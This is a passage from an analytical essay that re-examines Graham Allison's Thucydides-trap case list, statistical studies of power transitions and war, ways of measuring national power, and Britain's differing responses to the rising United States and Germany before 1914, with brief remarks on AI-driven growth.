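Chan names the Spanish-American War and Western powers' Opium Wars against a declining China among the cases Allison left out, and both would add to the number of wars. The other omissions he names are peaceful. In economic size, Germany overtook Russia; Japan overtook Britain, France and Germany; and China has since overtaken all five, without a war in any of these cases. The Oxford scholar Rosemary Foot raises a similar objection in a roundtable with Jackson, White and Morley, *Is War with China Coming?* She asks why Allison's list omits the Soviet Union,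 a dissatisfied great power that China, Germany and Japan all overtook. She also proposes adding Japan's economic challenge to the United States from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. In 1990, about 68 percent of Americans considered that challenge a greater threat than the Soviet military, so the ruling power did fear its rival.

Not all the transitions Allison omits were peaceful. Levy regards the shift from Spanish to French dominance in Europe, complete by about 1648, as a clear power transition. It has no entry of its own in Allison's list, and France and Spain were at war from 1635 to 1659.

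Allison's team responds to the charge of missing cases by saying that it sought "the entire universe of cases", not a sample. The Belfer Center cites a handbook of political methodology to argue that "standard issues of selection bias do not arise" when researchers have every case. That is correct, but the team does not have every case. It was already collecting more for a second phase of the project and inviting readers to propose others. Allison could better defend his list by arguing that some of Chan's overtakings did not displace a leading power. Britain, for example, had already lost its leading position when the Japanese economy passed the British one. But this argument would also count against including Germany after 1990.

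### How far the figure moves

None of these disputes has an obviously correct answer, so the table shows how much they matter by giving several counts that a reasonable historian could defend. The last column is a 95 percent interval, roughly the range of underlying rates of war that fit the observed number.

| Count | Wars | Rivalries | Share ending in war | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's list | 12 | 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
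| Leaving out Germany after 1990 | 12 | 15 | 80% | 55–93% |
| Counting the Second World War once | 11 | 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
| Adding Chan's omissions, grouped by rising power | 14 | 21 | 67% | 45–83% |
| Adding the project's own list of candidates | 19 | 30 | 63% | 46–78% |
| Adding Chan's omissions and counting every pair of states separately | 20 | 34 | 59% | 42–74% |

Leaving out Japan in 1941 has the same effect on the count as counting the Second World War once. The candidates come from the project's website, which lists fourteen further cases for the second phase. MacDougall found that seven of these had ended in war and seven had not.

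The effect of adding the cases Chan says Allison omitted depends on how they are counted. Chan names two more rivalries that led to war and nine pairs of states in which one economy overtook another peacefully. If all nine count separately and Allison's cases stay as they are, the share of wars drops to 52 percent (14 of 27). But this count is inconsistent, because Allison combines Britain, France and Russia into one case in 1914, and France and Britain into one in 1853. Splitting those as well raises the share to 59 percent. Grouping Chan's peaceful cases by rising power instead, as Allison does with his own cases, gives 67 percent.

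The critics have shown that "75 percent" is one of several defensible figures, and that most of the others are lower. But in every version of the count, more than half of the rivalries led to war at some point, so the critics have not shown that power shifts were usually peaceful.

The intervals are wide because there are only sixteen cases. In Allison's count, the share of cases that ended in war, p, is 0.75, and the number of cases, n, is 16. A standard method, the Wilson interval (with z = 1.96 for 95 percent), gives a range centred on (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n), which is 0.70, and extending z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n), which is 0.20, to either side. The range is therefore from about 51 to 90 percent. If every rivalry were a fair coin toss between war and peace, sixteen of them would produce twelve or more wars about 4 percent of the time.

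Allison uses the sixteen cases to judge how likely a war between the United States and China is. This treats them as evidence about a seventeenth case, so their small number matters and the interval is needed even if the list includes every past case, as claimed. A complete list would make the interval unnecessary only for describing the past, because there would be no sampling error.

The method also assumes that the result of one case has no effect on another, but the cases are plainly not independent. Germany's defeat in the First World War left grievances that Hitler used to prepare for the Second, and Japan might not have attacked in 1941 if Germany had not already conquered or tied down the European powers that had colonies in Asia. A repeated or connected case adds less information than an independent one. If the sixteen carry only as much information as ten independent cases, the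 interval widens to between 44 and 92 percent.

### The New York University replication

Graduate students and faculty at New York University repeated the project and published their results on a website, last updated in September 2025. They used the same research question, variables, method and literature as the Harvard team. Their study therefore tests whether other researchers who follow the same procedure arrive at the same list, but it could not correct a bias in the histories both teams consulted.

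The NYU researchers found 21 rivalries, compared with Harvard's sixteen. Before calculating the rate of war, they removed three that they considered mainly dynastic or religious and so irrelevant to the United States and China: the Habsburgs against France, England against the Habsburgs and France, and Great Britain against France. Of the remaining eighteen, twelve ended in war, or 67 percent. They made what they regarded as the same exclusions from Harvard's list and got ten wars in fourteen cases, or 71 percent.

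The exclusions are hard to justify as they stand. The team removed two rivalries from Harvard's list but kept Sweden's war against the Habsburgs and the Ottoman wars. The Swedish king raised money across Europe as the champion of the Protestants, and religion was at least as prominent in the Ottoman wars. Removing those conflicts too would leave eight wars in twelve cases, or 67 percent, so the rate would again change little even though the list would change a good deal.

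The NYU team also criticizes Harvard for never formally defining its rising and ruling powers. They think war is the wrong outcome to measure because it comes at the end of a long deterioration in relations. They would instead measure the quality of relations between the two states. This would distinguish Britain's accommodation of the United States from the Cold War, but it would require many more judgments than counting deaths.

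The NYU researchers' main conclusion is about the period since 1945, which they call post-Westphalian. Neither list has a war between a rising and a ruling power in that period, and they credit what they call the rules-based international order. They expect a conflict between the United States and China to consist of economic pressure, cyber operations or, at worst, a proxy war. They may well be right, since nuclear weapons alone give a strong reason for caution. But each list has only two cases from these years. Even if the risk of war in each rivalry were still 75 percent, both would stay peaceful about one time in sixteen, and at 50 percent, one time in four. Including the later peaceful overtakings that Chan and Foot mention would make the argument stronger.

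### The missing comparison group

Suppose that all the disputes over cases went Allison's way. The result would still leave half of this table empty:

| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals with a major power shift | 12 | 4 |
| Rivals without one | Not counted | Not counted |

Judging whether power shifts are dangerous requires the lower row, because Allison's figure is the same however many comparable rivals without a shift went to war. If three-quarters of them also did, the shift added no risk. If only a quarter did, the shift was associated with a tripling of the risk.

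A high rate of war in the lower row is plausible, because great powers fought often before 1815 and Allison's cases cover long periods. His rivalry between France and Britain includes 74 years of intermittent war, and the one between the Habsburgs and the Ottomans lasts more than 170 years. If two rivals have a 2 percent chance of going to war in any year, whatever happens to their relative strength, the chance of at least one war is 64 percent over fifty years (1 − 0.98^50) and 76 percent over seventy. A steady and fairly low annual risk could therefore produce Allison's result without any trap.

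The project offers some evidence about wars without a power shift. The Correlates of War data lists 95 wars between states since 1816, and the Belfer Center counts six that meet its criteria. Judging by the case file, these are the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, Japan's wars against China and Russia, and the two world wars. The other 89, or 94 percent, had other origins. One was the Korean War, which Chan mentions because China and the United States fought each other in it when China was much weaker.

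The figure of six in 95 is the share of wars that followed a power shift, so it does not show that power shifts rarely lead to war. The trap concerns the share of power shifts that led to war, which is six in nine for the rivalries on Allison's list since 1816. Both figures can be correct, because there were few major power shifts and many wars, most of them between states too weak to qualify. The six wars also include the two deadliest of the 95. The other 89 show that states can fight without a power shift, and Allison's four peaceful cases show that a shift does not always lead to war. But as Levy points out, a factor can be neither necessary nor sufficient for war and still make it much more likely. Smoking is related to lung cancer in this way, and researchers established that by comparing smokers with nonsmokers.

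Even a higher rate of war in the upper row would not by itself show that power shifts cause war. Pairs of states with a power shift may differ from other pairs in ways that cause war independently, such as a shared border, an arms race or rival alliances. Chan complains that Allison does not try to separate these influences from the shift itself.

In an appendix to his book, Allison replies to seven criticisms that he calls straw men, one of which is that his set of cases is too small to support general laws or to be of use to social scientists. His reply, which the commentator Richard Hanania quotes in full in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, begins with "Agreed" and says that his aim was "to explore a phenomenon", not to provide data for statisticians. Hanania objects that if the cases are too few for statisticians, they are also too few to support Allison's 2015 forecast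 that war is more likely than not.

Hanania is right about the forecast, but the objection doesn't refute Allison's more modest claim that power shifts among great powers have often come before wars and deserve attention. Allison can make that claim without a percentage.

### What the case histories can still show

If the purpose is to explore, the histories of Allison's cases are more useful than the count. MacDougall suggests examining each case in detail and listing how it resembles and differs from the present. Two comparisons are relevant to the theories of power shifts and to AI.

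The cases also differ in who attacked first. By the Belfer Center's accounts, the rising power did so in seven of the twelve violent rivalries: the Ottomans, Sweden, England against the Dutch, revolutionary France, Japan twice, and Germany in 1939. The ruling power did so in four, all involving France, which encouraged its allies to invade Habsburg lands in 1521, crossed the Rhine in 1688, joined Britain in declaring war on Russia in 1854, and declared war on Prussia in 1870. The twelfth case, Germany in 1914, fits neither group neatly because Germany was rising relative to Britain but worried about Russia. This tally favours Organski and Kugler, who expect the challenger to attack, over theories that expect the declining state to attack.

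Differing motives complicate the cases. An English general said of the Dutch wars, "What we want is more of the trade the Dutch now have", as a dissatisfied challenger might. But Sweden and Japan were rising powers that expected to be worse off if they waited. Sweden's king argued for invading Germany before the Habsburgs could establish themselves on the Baltic, and Japan faced an embargo in 1941. France in 1870 thought it had to fight before Prussia grew stronger, but Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, had deliberately provoked the French because he wanted a war to unite Germany. Levy thinks that scholars on all sides have paid too little attention to who starts these wars and when.

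The cases can also be compared by how the rising power grew. Chan distinguishes growth at home from growth by conquest, and many of Allison's violent cases involve conquest. The Ottomans doubled their territory and tax revenue by taking Egypt, Syria and Arabia. Sweden captured ports along the Baltic. Prussia's population went from a third of France's in 1820 to almost four-fifths in 1870, largely because it annexed its neighbours. A government that sees a rival grow by conquest has reason to fear being the next victim, even if the overall balance of power hardly changes.

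A state that gained strength from AI would, at least at first, grow at home, through its laboratories, data centres and power stations, so wars of conquest are a poor guide to how other states would respond. The closer precedents among Allison's sixteen cases are the United States and Germany, whose industrial economies outgrew Britain's in the decades before 1914.

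## Larger datasets: do overtakings predict war?

Allison's count doesn't include rivals without a power shift for comparison, but other researchers had made that comparison long before. In 1980 Organski and Kugler published the first large test of power transition theory, which holds that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state. Later studies have covered more countries and longer periods, but their results conflict, largely because researchers measure national power differently and count different pairs of states as rivals.

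### Tests that support the theory

For *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler divided the years after 1860 into periods of roughly two decades and compared pairs of great powers within each. They measured power by gross national product, a country's total output. Their main result concerns "contenders", the few states strong enough to compete for first place:

| Pair of contenders in a given period | No war | War |
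|---|---|---|
| Unequal in power | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

Contenders went to war in half of the cases where one overtook the other and in none of the rest. This is much better evidence than a list of rivalries because the first two rows provide a comparison group. But de Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) point out in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities* that Organski and Kugler found this pattern only among contenders, not among great powers in general. Organski and Kugler also did not measure dissatisfaction, so they tested only half of their theory.

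Twenty cases is also a very small sample. If overtaking had nothing to do with war, all five wars would fall in the bottom row about 1.6 percent of the time. But that figure treats every pair as a separate event, and a world war involves several pairs at once. If the five pairs fought in only three independent outbreaks of war, the figure would be about 11 percent, and chance would be a plausible explanation.

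Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, had serious objections to the original procedure and repeated the test with different power scores, compiled by Charles Doran and Wes Parsons. The link between overtaking and war held up at the usual 5 percent level of significance, this time for all the major powers as well as for the strongest three or four.

Their later article, *Escalation to world war* (1992), explains that they divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of roughly twenty years to avoid fitting the periods to the wars. They treated two states as unequal if their scores differed by 20 percent or more in any year. The periods leave out most of the fighting in the two world wars, so wartime damage could not have caused many of the overtakings that were supposed to explain those wars. But two of the periods still end in 1914 and 1939, and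 the other weakness remains because each world war again supplies many of the warring pairs.

Woosang Kim extended the tests back to 1648 and drew attention to alliances. In their statistical work on power shifts, Kim and Morrow found that measures of a state's strength have to include the support it can expect from allies. Declining powers tend to look for allies, so a rising state that has passed its rival in its own resources may not pass it in total strength, allies included, until years later, if ever. Germany's economy passed Britain's shortly before 1914, but Germany did not pass Britain, France and Russia together.

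Douglas Lemke asked whether the theory also works among weaker states. He divided much of the world into regional hierarchies, each with its own leading state, and found that overtakings mattered there too. He grouped the states by estimating how far each could send an army, based on terrain and historical travel speeds. He and Suzanne Werner also tried to measure a challenger's commitment to change before war broke out, by checking whether it was arming unusually fast. This is better than calling a state dissatisfied because it fought, but states also arm when they feel threatened.

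Lemke's method puts China and India in different regions because the Himalayas lie between them, yet they fought a war in 1962. Fogg (2009), in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, an MIT master's thesis, replaced the regions with a sliding scale on which two states matter more to each other the stronger and closer they are. The dataset has more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001. Fogg found that faster shifts in power made war more likely, as Fearon's and Powell's models predict. Fogg also found that the state that wanted to change the existing order did not usually provoke the war, contrary to what Organski and Kugler expected.

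The dataset is less informative than its size suggests. There have been only 95 wars between states since 1816, so almost all the observations are of pairs at peace, and many of the states that did fight were weak. More observations of this kind make the average across all countries more precise, but they add no wars between great powers.

### Are transitions rare and mostly peaceful?

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject nearly every part of the theory. They find that power transitions are very rare, that most have been peaceful, and that they seldom come from one economy growing faster than another. They also find that transitions are more often the result of wars than the cause. They doubt that any state has ever dominated the international system long enough to arrange it for its own benefit. If they are right, a challenger would have no leader's order to overthrow.

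Much depends on their measure of power, which multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its population. On this measure, Russia took the lead from Spain in the early 1700s and kept it until 1895, when the United States passed it. China passed the United States in the 1980s. The states fought no war over any of these changes, so transitions look rare and peaceful. But few people in 1850 thought Russia was stronger than Britain, and few in 1989 thought China was stronger than the United States. A government is unlikely to start a preventive war because it has lost a lead if it hasn't noticed the loss. And because the measure ranks Russia, and later the United States, ahead of Britain, Germany's overtaking of Britain does not count as a change at the top.

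Their claim that wars cause transitions also conflicts with a well-known finding from Organski and Kugler's *The War Ledger*, that defeated states recover within about two decades, after which every combatant is roughly where it would have been without the war. If so, wars cannot be the main cause of lasting transitions. Both findings could be true of different wars, because a state can replace factories much more easily than lost provinces. West Germany and Japan rebuilt quickly after 1945, but Sweden never regained the position it lost to Russia in 1721, and Austria-Hungary ceased to exist in 1918.

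### Ninety-four wars since 1648

Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), starts with wars and asks who began them and why, rather than starting with power shifts and asking how many led to war. His dataset covers 94 wars since 1648 that killed more than 1,000 people and involved at least one great, dominant or rising power. He assigned the motives himself, from historians' accounts and some original documents.

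Lebow classifies 62 of 107 motives, or 58 percent, as standing, meaning a state's rank and reputation among other states. Security accounts for 18 percent and material gain for 7 percent. Rising powers mostly attacked weak or declining states, because beating them was an easy way to win recognition, while attacking the leading power would have alienated the group of powers they wanted to join. By Lebow's count, rising and dominant powers fought each other only twice, when England joined France's war against Spain in the mid-seventeenth century and when China fought American forces in Korea in 1950. In *Washington Monthly*, Lebow and the classicist Daniel Tompkins conclude that the data contain no wars of power transition.

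That conclusion follows largely from his categories. Lebow recognizes no dominant power between 1815 and 1917, and he classes Germany as an established great power from 1871, so the First World War could not count as a war between a rising and a dominant power, whatever its causes. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 could not count either, because he stops treating Japan as a rising power in 1905. He stops treating China as one in 1990, so a future war between China and the United States would not count. The figure of two is also hard to reconcile with his categories. France was dominant and Prussia was rising in the Seven Years' War, and they fought on opposite sides. The United States and Italy also fought on opposite sides in the Second World War, when the United States was dominant and Italy, which he classes as a rising power until 1943, was still rising.

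Lebow's totals also contain inconsistencies, one of which affects how rising powers compare with other great powers. In one passage dominant powers start 24 wars and rising powers 29, but later the numbers are 21 and 16. By his count, states spent a combined 643 years as rising powers, so rising powers started either 4.5 or 2.5 wars per hundred years, depending on which total is right. The rate for great powers that were neither rising nor dominant was 3.9. The claim that rising powers are unusually aggressive therefore holds only with the higher total. Dominant powers are the most aggressive with either total, at 8.5 to 9.7 wars per hundred years.

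Motives are also harder to count than wars. Lebow tried to be fair to rival theories. For example, he gave security and standing equal weight in 1914, although he thinks standing mattered more. But the two are hard to separate. A government may fear losing rank because weaker states get worse bargains, which is the mechanism in Fearon's model.

Lebow identifies nine wars that drew in most of the great powers, and attributes six of them to miscalculated escalation, in which the attacker expected a short war against an isolated, weaker opponent and other powers then joined in. The side that started the war lost in eight of the nine. The six escalations support Kim and Morrow's view that great wars grow out of small ones. Counting attacks by one leading state on the other will therefore miss the usual route to a great-power war.

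### What the declining state thinks it can win

In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) looked for power shifts between 1860 and 1945 in which one great power's economy gained at least 20 percent on another's over about a decade. He kept those in which the declining state's planners saw the rising state as their main enemy in the region. Of the twelve cases that met both criteria, ten ended in war.

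Lee argues that whether a power shift leads to war depends on the declining state's military strategy. A manoeuvre strategy aims to win quickly by getting behind the enemy's army and cutting its communications, as Germany did to France in 1940. An attrition strategy wears down the enemy's main force in frontal battles. Manoeuvre promises victory with few losses, and because it relies on surprise, the rising state underestimates the threat and concedes too little to prevent a war. The declining state also has limited time to attack, since a growing rival can eventually defend its weak points.

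All five declining states with a manoeuvre strategy attacked, as Lee's theory predicts. The theory also predicts peace when the declining state has only an attrition strategy, but five of those seven shifts ended in war. Lee's theory correctly predicts both the outcome and the attacker in seven of the twelve cases, compared with four for Copeland's theory and two for power transition theory.

Each world war accounts for four of the ten violent shifts. The First World War appears as Germany against Russia, Austria against Russia, Germany against France, and Germany against Britain. Counting each world war once leaves four wars and two peaceful shifts (Britain and the United States before 1914, and Russia and Germany from 1870 to 1890). The selection is also biased towards war, because two states whose generals already regard each other as the main enemy are more likely to fight than two states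 chosen for their growth rates alone.

Allison treats Japan in 1941 as the rising power, whereas Lee treats it as the declining one because the American economy was growing faster in the years before Pearl Harbor. Both descriptions are defensible, since Japan had risen for decades but was then losing ground. Declining states attacked first in six of Lee's ten violent cases, while rising states did so in seven of Allison's twelve. Lee and Allison therefore disagree about who starts wars partly because they measure growth over different lengths of time.

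Despite these flaws, the result for manoeuvre strategies is worth taking seriously. It fits Copeland's account of a state that expects to win now but to be in a hopeless position later, and it implies that a state's war plan can create that expectation without a large lead in resources. Rovner's fear that AI will persuade governments they can paralyse an opponent with a first blow concerns the same kind of plan.

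### Powers that retreat and powers that stall

A declining state has choices other than war. In *Graceful Decline?*, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011) counted eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the GDP rankings. In fifteen of them, the declining power retrenched by cutting military spending, reducing commitments or relying more on allies. Those powers were more likely to recover their rank than the three that did not retrench. Their later book, *Twilight of the Titans*, presents retrenchment as a calculated choice to save resources for later competition.

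These cases help correct for lists that start from wars, but most of them were not dangerous. *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020), a review of four books on power transitions, objects that few of the declining states in MacDonald and Parent's case studies had any immediate fear for their survival. Britain facing Germany in 1908 is the exception, but the review argues that Britain should not count as retrenching. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 and raised its naval budget every year until the First World War. This case is the most relevant to the Thucydides trap, so losing it weakens the argument more than losing one case in eighteen normally would.

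MacDonald and Parent also find that retrenchment is harder for a state used to first place, and easier for one with allies that can help contain the rising power. The United States is used to first place and, according to the review, has no third great power in East Asia to rely on, since Japan is ageing and India is too weak at sea. Others would give more weight to Japan and India acting with American help.

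Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks the most dangerous state may be one whose rapid growth has slowed, rather than one still rising or already in decline. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he examines great powers over the past century and a half that grew quickly and then slowed for years. They tended to repress dissent at home and expand abroad in search of markets and resources. Russia pushed into Manchuria around 1900, which led to war with Japan, and the United States built a large navy and took Spain's colonies after the depression of the 1890s. Such a state has the means and ambition to expand, but can no longer expect its position to improve if it waits.

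The pattern helps explain Japan's two labels and why a rival's continued growth might be less alarming than its sudden end. It is less useful for predicting war between the leading states, because Beckley measures expansion, which includes trade pressure and colonies. The American case ended in a war against Spain rather than against Britain, the leading naval power. There have also been few such slowdowns, and a government's other reasons for expanding are hard to rule out.

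### How to measure national power

These studies disagree about which states overtook which, because no measure of power is obviously right. GDP measures everything a country produces, but not how much of it the government can use. To account for this, Organski and Kugler included estimates of governments' political capacity alongside national resources in their archived dataset, *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974*. The Correlates of War index, which Fogg used, averages a country's share of the world's military spending, soldiers, energy use, iron and steel, total population and city population. It favours large countries with heavy industry and has no component for technology or efficiency.

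Beckley's main objection, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), is that all such totals ignore costs. A country with a huge population produces a great deal, but it also has to feed, police and care for its people. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War even though China's economy was larger. Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per person, as a rough guide to what is left after costs. Lebow and Valentino multiply GDP by population, so for a given GDP, a larger population raises a country's score on their measure and lowers it on Beckley's.

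The effect is easy to see with Allison's figures for China and the United States in 2014, when China had about 4.3 times as many people:

| Measure | China compared with the United States, 2014 |
|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | 60% |
| GDP adjusted for prices | 101% |
| Price-adjusted GDP × population | about 430% |
| Price-adjusted GDP × GDP per person | about 24% |

China was therefore far behind, level or far ahead, depending on the measure, and a researcher could use any of these answers to decide whether an overtaking had happened. For predicting wars, the best measure is probably the one that governments believed, since their expectations give them a reason to fight. Lebow uses perceived power for this reason when he decides which states were dominant. But historians learn what governments believed partly from the wars they fought, which makes this measure less independent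 of the wars it is meant to predict.

The choice of measure would matter even more if AI raised a country's output without adding people. If output doubled and population stayed the same, the country's score would double on GDP and on Lebow and Valentino's measure, but quadruple on Beckley's. Its score on an index based on soldiers, steel and city-dwellers might barely change.

Results also depend on which pairs of countries researchers count. Organski and Kugler found a clear link between overtaking and war among contenders but not among great powers in general, while Houweling and Siccama found one in both groups. Lee kept only pairs with a record of hostility and found war in five-sixths of them. Lebow and Valentino looked at transitions more broadly and found that most were peaceful. When a country overtakes a distant one with which it has no dispute, researchers who include all overtakings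 count it as peaceful, while those who require a record of hostility leave it out.

### How much risk a shift adds

The evidence mostly supports the claim that power shifts raise the risk of war between rival great powers. Organski and Kugler found this increased risk in one dataset, Houweling and Siccama in another, and Fogg in a third that includes nearly all states. Lebow and Valentino's objections are strongest against the traditional version of the claim, in which a challenger attacks the leader to rewrite its rules. They are weaker against the simpler claim that power shifts make wars of some kind more likely, especially since Lebow himself finds that dominant powers are very aggressive.

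Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the risk rises. In the *War Ledger* table, the rate of war among contenders goes from zero in ten to five in ten, but the 95 percent intervals are 0 to 28 percent and 24 to 76 percent. The true difference could be very large or close to zero. Counting the world wars fewer times would widen both intervals.

The frequency of great-power war has also changed over time. By Lebow's figures, the great powers spent 95 percent of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries at war, 71 percent of the eighteenth, and 29 percent of the years from 1815 to 1914. Power shifts in 1650 and 1900 therefore require different comparison groups. Most rivalries in the earlier period would have ended in war with or without a shift, which is one reason to distrust any single percentage covering five hundred years.

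A power shift can make war much more likely and still usually end in peace. If two rivals have a 1 percent chance of going to war in an ordinary year and a power shift doubles that chance, the chance of war over twenty years rises from 18 percent to 33 percent. Two-thirds of such shifts would still pass without a war. In the *War Ledger* data, half of the overtakings were peaceful, even though every war followed one. Lee's ten in twelve is the only result here that resembles Allison's twelve in sixteen, and it comes from pairs that already regarded each other as enemies.

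Fogg's finding about speed is the most relevant to AI, but there is little historical basis for extending it to much faster shifts. Lee's threshold for a major shift was a 20 percent change in relative output over about a decade. If AI produced a change of that size in a year or two, it would be faster than almost any shift in these datasets, apart from those caused by war or a state's collapse.

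## Britain's two challengers: the United States and Germany before 1914

The states in large datasets differ in almost every respect, so it is hard to tell why one power shift led to war and another did not. Britain before 1914 allows a closer comparison because two rising powers outgrew it in the same few decades, and often the same ministers and admirals decided how to respond to both. Britain repeatedly gave way to the United States, but it outbuilt Germany at sea, drew closer to Germany's enemies and went to war with it in 1914. Allison counts the American case as one of his four peaceful cases and the German case as one of his twelve wars.

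Britain went to war with Germany in 1914, although the United States had outgrown it by more. According to the Belfer Center, by 1914 the United States used three times as much energy as Britain and produced three times as much iron and steel, while Germany produced twice as much steel as Britain. The size of the shift in power therefore does not explain why Britain fought Germany and not the United States.

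### How Britain gave way to the United States

The American economy passed Britain's in the early 1870s and that of the whole British Empire by 1916. Overtaking Britain had little effect on relations between the two countries for about twenty years, because the United States kept a small navy and was busy settling the West.

The first serious test was Venezuela's border dispute with the colony of British Guiana (now Guyana). Kori Schake's *Safe Passage* (2017) uses nine crises or points of tension, including this one, to trace how the United States gradually changed the rules Britain had set. Schake, an American scholar of security policy, also told the story in a talk at a London think tank (Henry Jackson Society, *Safe Passage*, 2018). Venezuela hired an American lobbyist, who wrote newspaper editorials accusing President Grover Cleveland of neglecting the Monroe Doctrine, the American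 warning of 1823 against new European colonies in the Americas. In 1895 Cleveland's secretary of state sent London a 12,000-word argument for submitting the dispute to arbitration. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, ignored it at first and then replied that Britain held as much of the continent as the United States did. Cleveland turned to Congress, where both houses voted unanimously for a policy that could have led to war.

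Investors on the New York Stock Exchange panicked. In January 1896 Salisbury warned his finance minister that war with America in the "not distant future" had become "something more than a possibility". Britain then agreed to arbitration, and in 1899 the tribunal awarded it most of the disputed land. Britain's main concession was therefore to accept the principle that the United States could intervene in a quarrel between Britain and a Latin American state.

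Britain gave up more in its later concessions. In 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, observed that the Americans could easily afford to build a fleet as large as Britain's and then a larger one, and said he would never quarrel with them if he could possibly avoid it. Under Britain's two-power standard, the navy had to have as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined. The Admiralty quietly left the United States out of this calculation, to the dismay of the War Office. American naval tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910, so counting it would have forced Britain to build far more ships just as Germany was expanding its own fleet. In 1904 the First Sea Lord, the navy's senior officer, told Selborne that Britain could not escape an "overwhelming and humiliating defeat" in a war with the United States, and that preparing for such a war was a waste of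 time.

Diplomacy moved in the same direction. An agreement of 1850 had barred both countries from exclusive control of a canal across Central America. Britain gave up this restriction in the Hay-Pauncefote Treaty of 1901, which let the United States build and run the Panama Canal alone. In 1903 a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one British judge settled the border between Alaska and Canada. The British judge sided with the Americans. The thesis *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere Anglo-American relations, 1895-1905* dates the friendship between the two countries from these two settlements. But the historian Anne Orde, quoted by the Belfer Center, writes that by the end of 1903 Britain had accepted American supremacy "from Venezuela to Alaska" through concessions for which it got nothing back.

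Salisbury regretted the growth of American power. He thought Britain could have reduced it to "manageable proportions" by intervening in the Civil War of 1861–65, and that no country gets two such chances. So at least one British leader thought about his country's decline in terms of preventive war, though only in hindsight.

### Why Britain did not fight the Americans

Any explanation has to account for why Britain began giving way to the United States in 1896, years before its navy thought a war would be hopeless, and why it did not treat Germany the same way.

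Britain had rivals more urgent than the United States. In the Council on Foreign Relations' excerpt from *How Enemies Become Friends*, Charles Kupchan, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that lasting peace between rivals starts when a state facing several threats makes a one-sided concession to remove one of them. The other state then responds with restraint, the two societies trade and mix more, and finally people on both sides come to think of each other as kin. His main example is Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906.

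The order of events fits this only in part. Germany did not pass its first large naval law until 1898, so fear of German battleships cannot explain the concession over Venezuela. But Britain was already worried about France and Russia, and its empire was expensive to defend. Germany matters more for the concessions of 1901 to 1903. Selborne said that he would go to great lengths to avoid quarrelling with the Americans, and about a year later, in 1902, he wrote that the Germans were building their navy for a war with Britain. If Orde is right that the Americans gave nothing in return, though, Kupchan's second stage had hardly begun by the time Britain had made its main concessions.

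In Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (2012), Seva Gunitsky also points out that Kupchan does not examine the many cases in which a show of weakness may have encouraged an attack. Gunitsky finds it odd that the theory requires the conceding state to be weak enough to need peace but strong enough that its concession does not look like surrender. Britain was in this position around 1900, since it was overstretched but still had the world's largest navy, though few declining states will be so well placed.

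Having several enemies also does not explain why Britain chose to appease the United States in particular. In principle, it could have appeased Germany and concentrated on opposing the United States. One reason it did not is that it could resist Germany with the help of France and Russia, which lay on either side of Germany, while the United States had no strong neighbour that Britain could recruit as an ally.

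Distance is another reason, since the quarrels with the United States concerned places thousands of miles from London, and losing them would not have left Britain open to invasion or starvation. The review *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* makes this its main objection to treating the case as a model. It argues that wars over primacy happen where the great powers live and fear for their survival, whereas Britain was giving up peripheral positions, as overextended states often do.

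Distance alone had not made Britain yield to the United States in the past. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Britannica a Nautical Chart for Pax Americana* describes how British naval power had earlier deterred the United States in North America, despite the distance and America's greater resources on the continent. In the Oregon dispute of the 1840s, by Schake's account, President James Polk backed down only when Britain began moving troops west from Ontario and assembling a fleet to bombard cities on the American east coast. By 1903 the United States had grown stronger, and Britain was less likely to get its way.

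The change was worse for Britain because of Canada, a large British possession with a long land border that the navy could not defend. The United States could respond to a defeat at sea by invading it, which helps explain why the First Sea Lord was so pessimistic in 1904. It is less clear that Britain would have lost a war in 1895. Schake thinks there is "no question" that the United States would have lost, and asks why Britain did not enforce its own rules while it still could.

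Bargaining theory makes her question harder. If Britain expected to win in 1895 but to lose within a decade, it was much like the declining state that attacks in the two-period example. Britain most likely held back because a victory would not have lasted. Sinking American ships or shelling New York would not have stopped a country of about 70 million people from growing, and it would have made that country an enemy. A war in the 1860s could have had a permanent effect, because it might have split the United States in two. Schake suggests that Lord Palmerston, the prime minister at the time, held back partly because Abraham Lincoln's government could have used its Irish and Scottish immigrants to stir up unrest in Britain. Salisbury's regret is therefore consistent with his restraint, because by the time he saw the danger clearly, no war that Britain could win would have removed it.

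The slow pace of the shift may partly explain why Britain and the United States stayed at peace, although Germany rose no faster. The Alaska settlement came about thirty years after the American economy overtook Britain's, and each concession was small enough for Britain to accept without endangering its next position. This resembles the series of small demands that stays peaceful in Fearon's later work. Germany made half as much steel as Britain in 1870 and twice as much in 1914, and its share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8 percent in 1860 to 14.8 percent in 1913, slightly more than Britain's. Britain had time to adjust to both countries, and it used that time to conciliate the United States and arm against Germany.

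### Did shared values keep the peace?

Schake's own explanation is that the two countries came to resemble each other. *A Tale of Two Hegemons*, an adapted excerpt from her book, lists the end of slavery in America, the widening of the vote in Britain, investment across the Atlantic and America's new experience of ruling foreign territory. This similarity was more specific than a common language or ancestry, which had not prevented wars in 1775 and 1812. By the end of the nineteenth century, she argues, each country thought itself like the other and unlike everyone else. This belief gave them room to compromise in a crisis and made the United States look safer than the other two rising powers, Germany and Japan. As evidence, she cites an open letter in which some 350 members of the British parliament called for arbitration of any future dispute with the United States.

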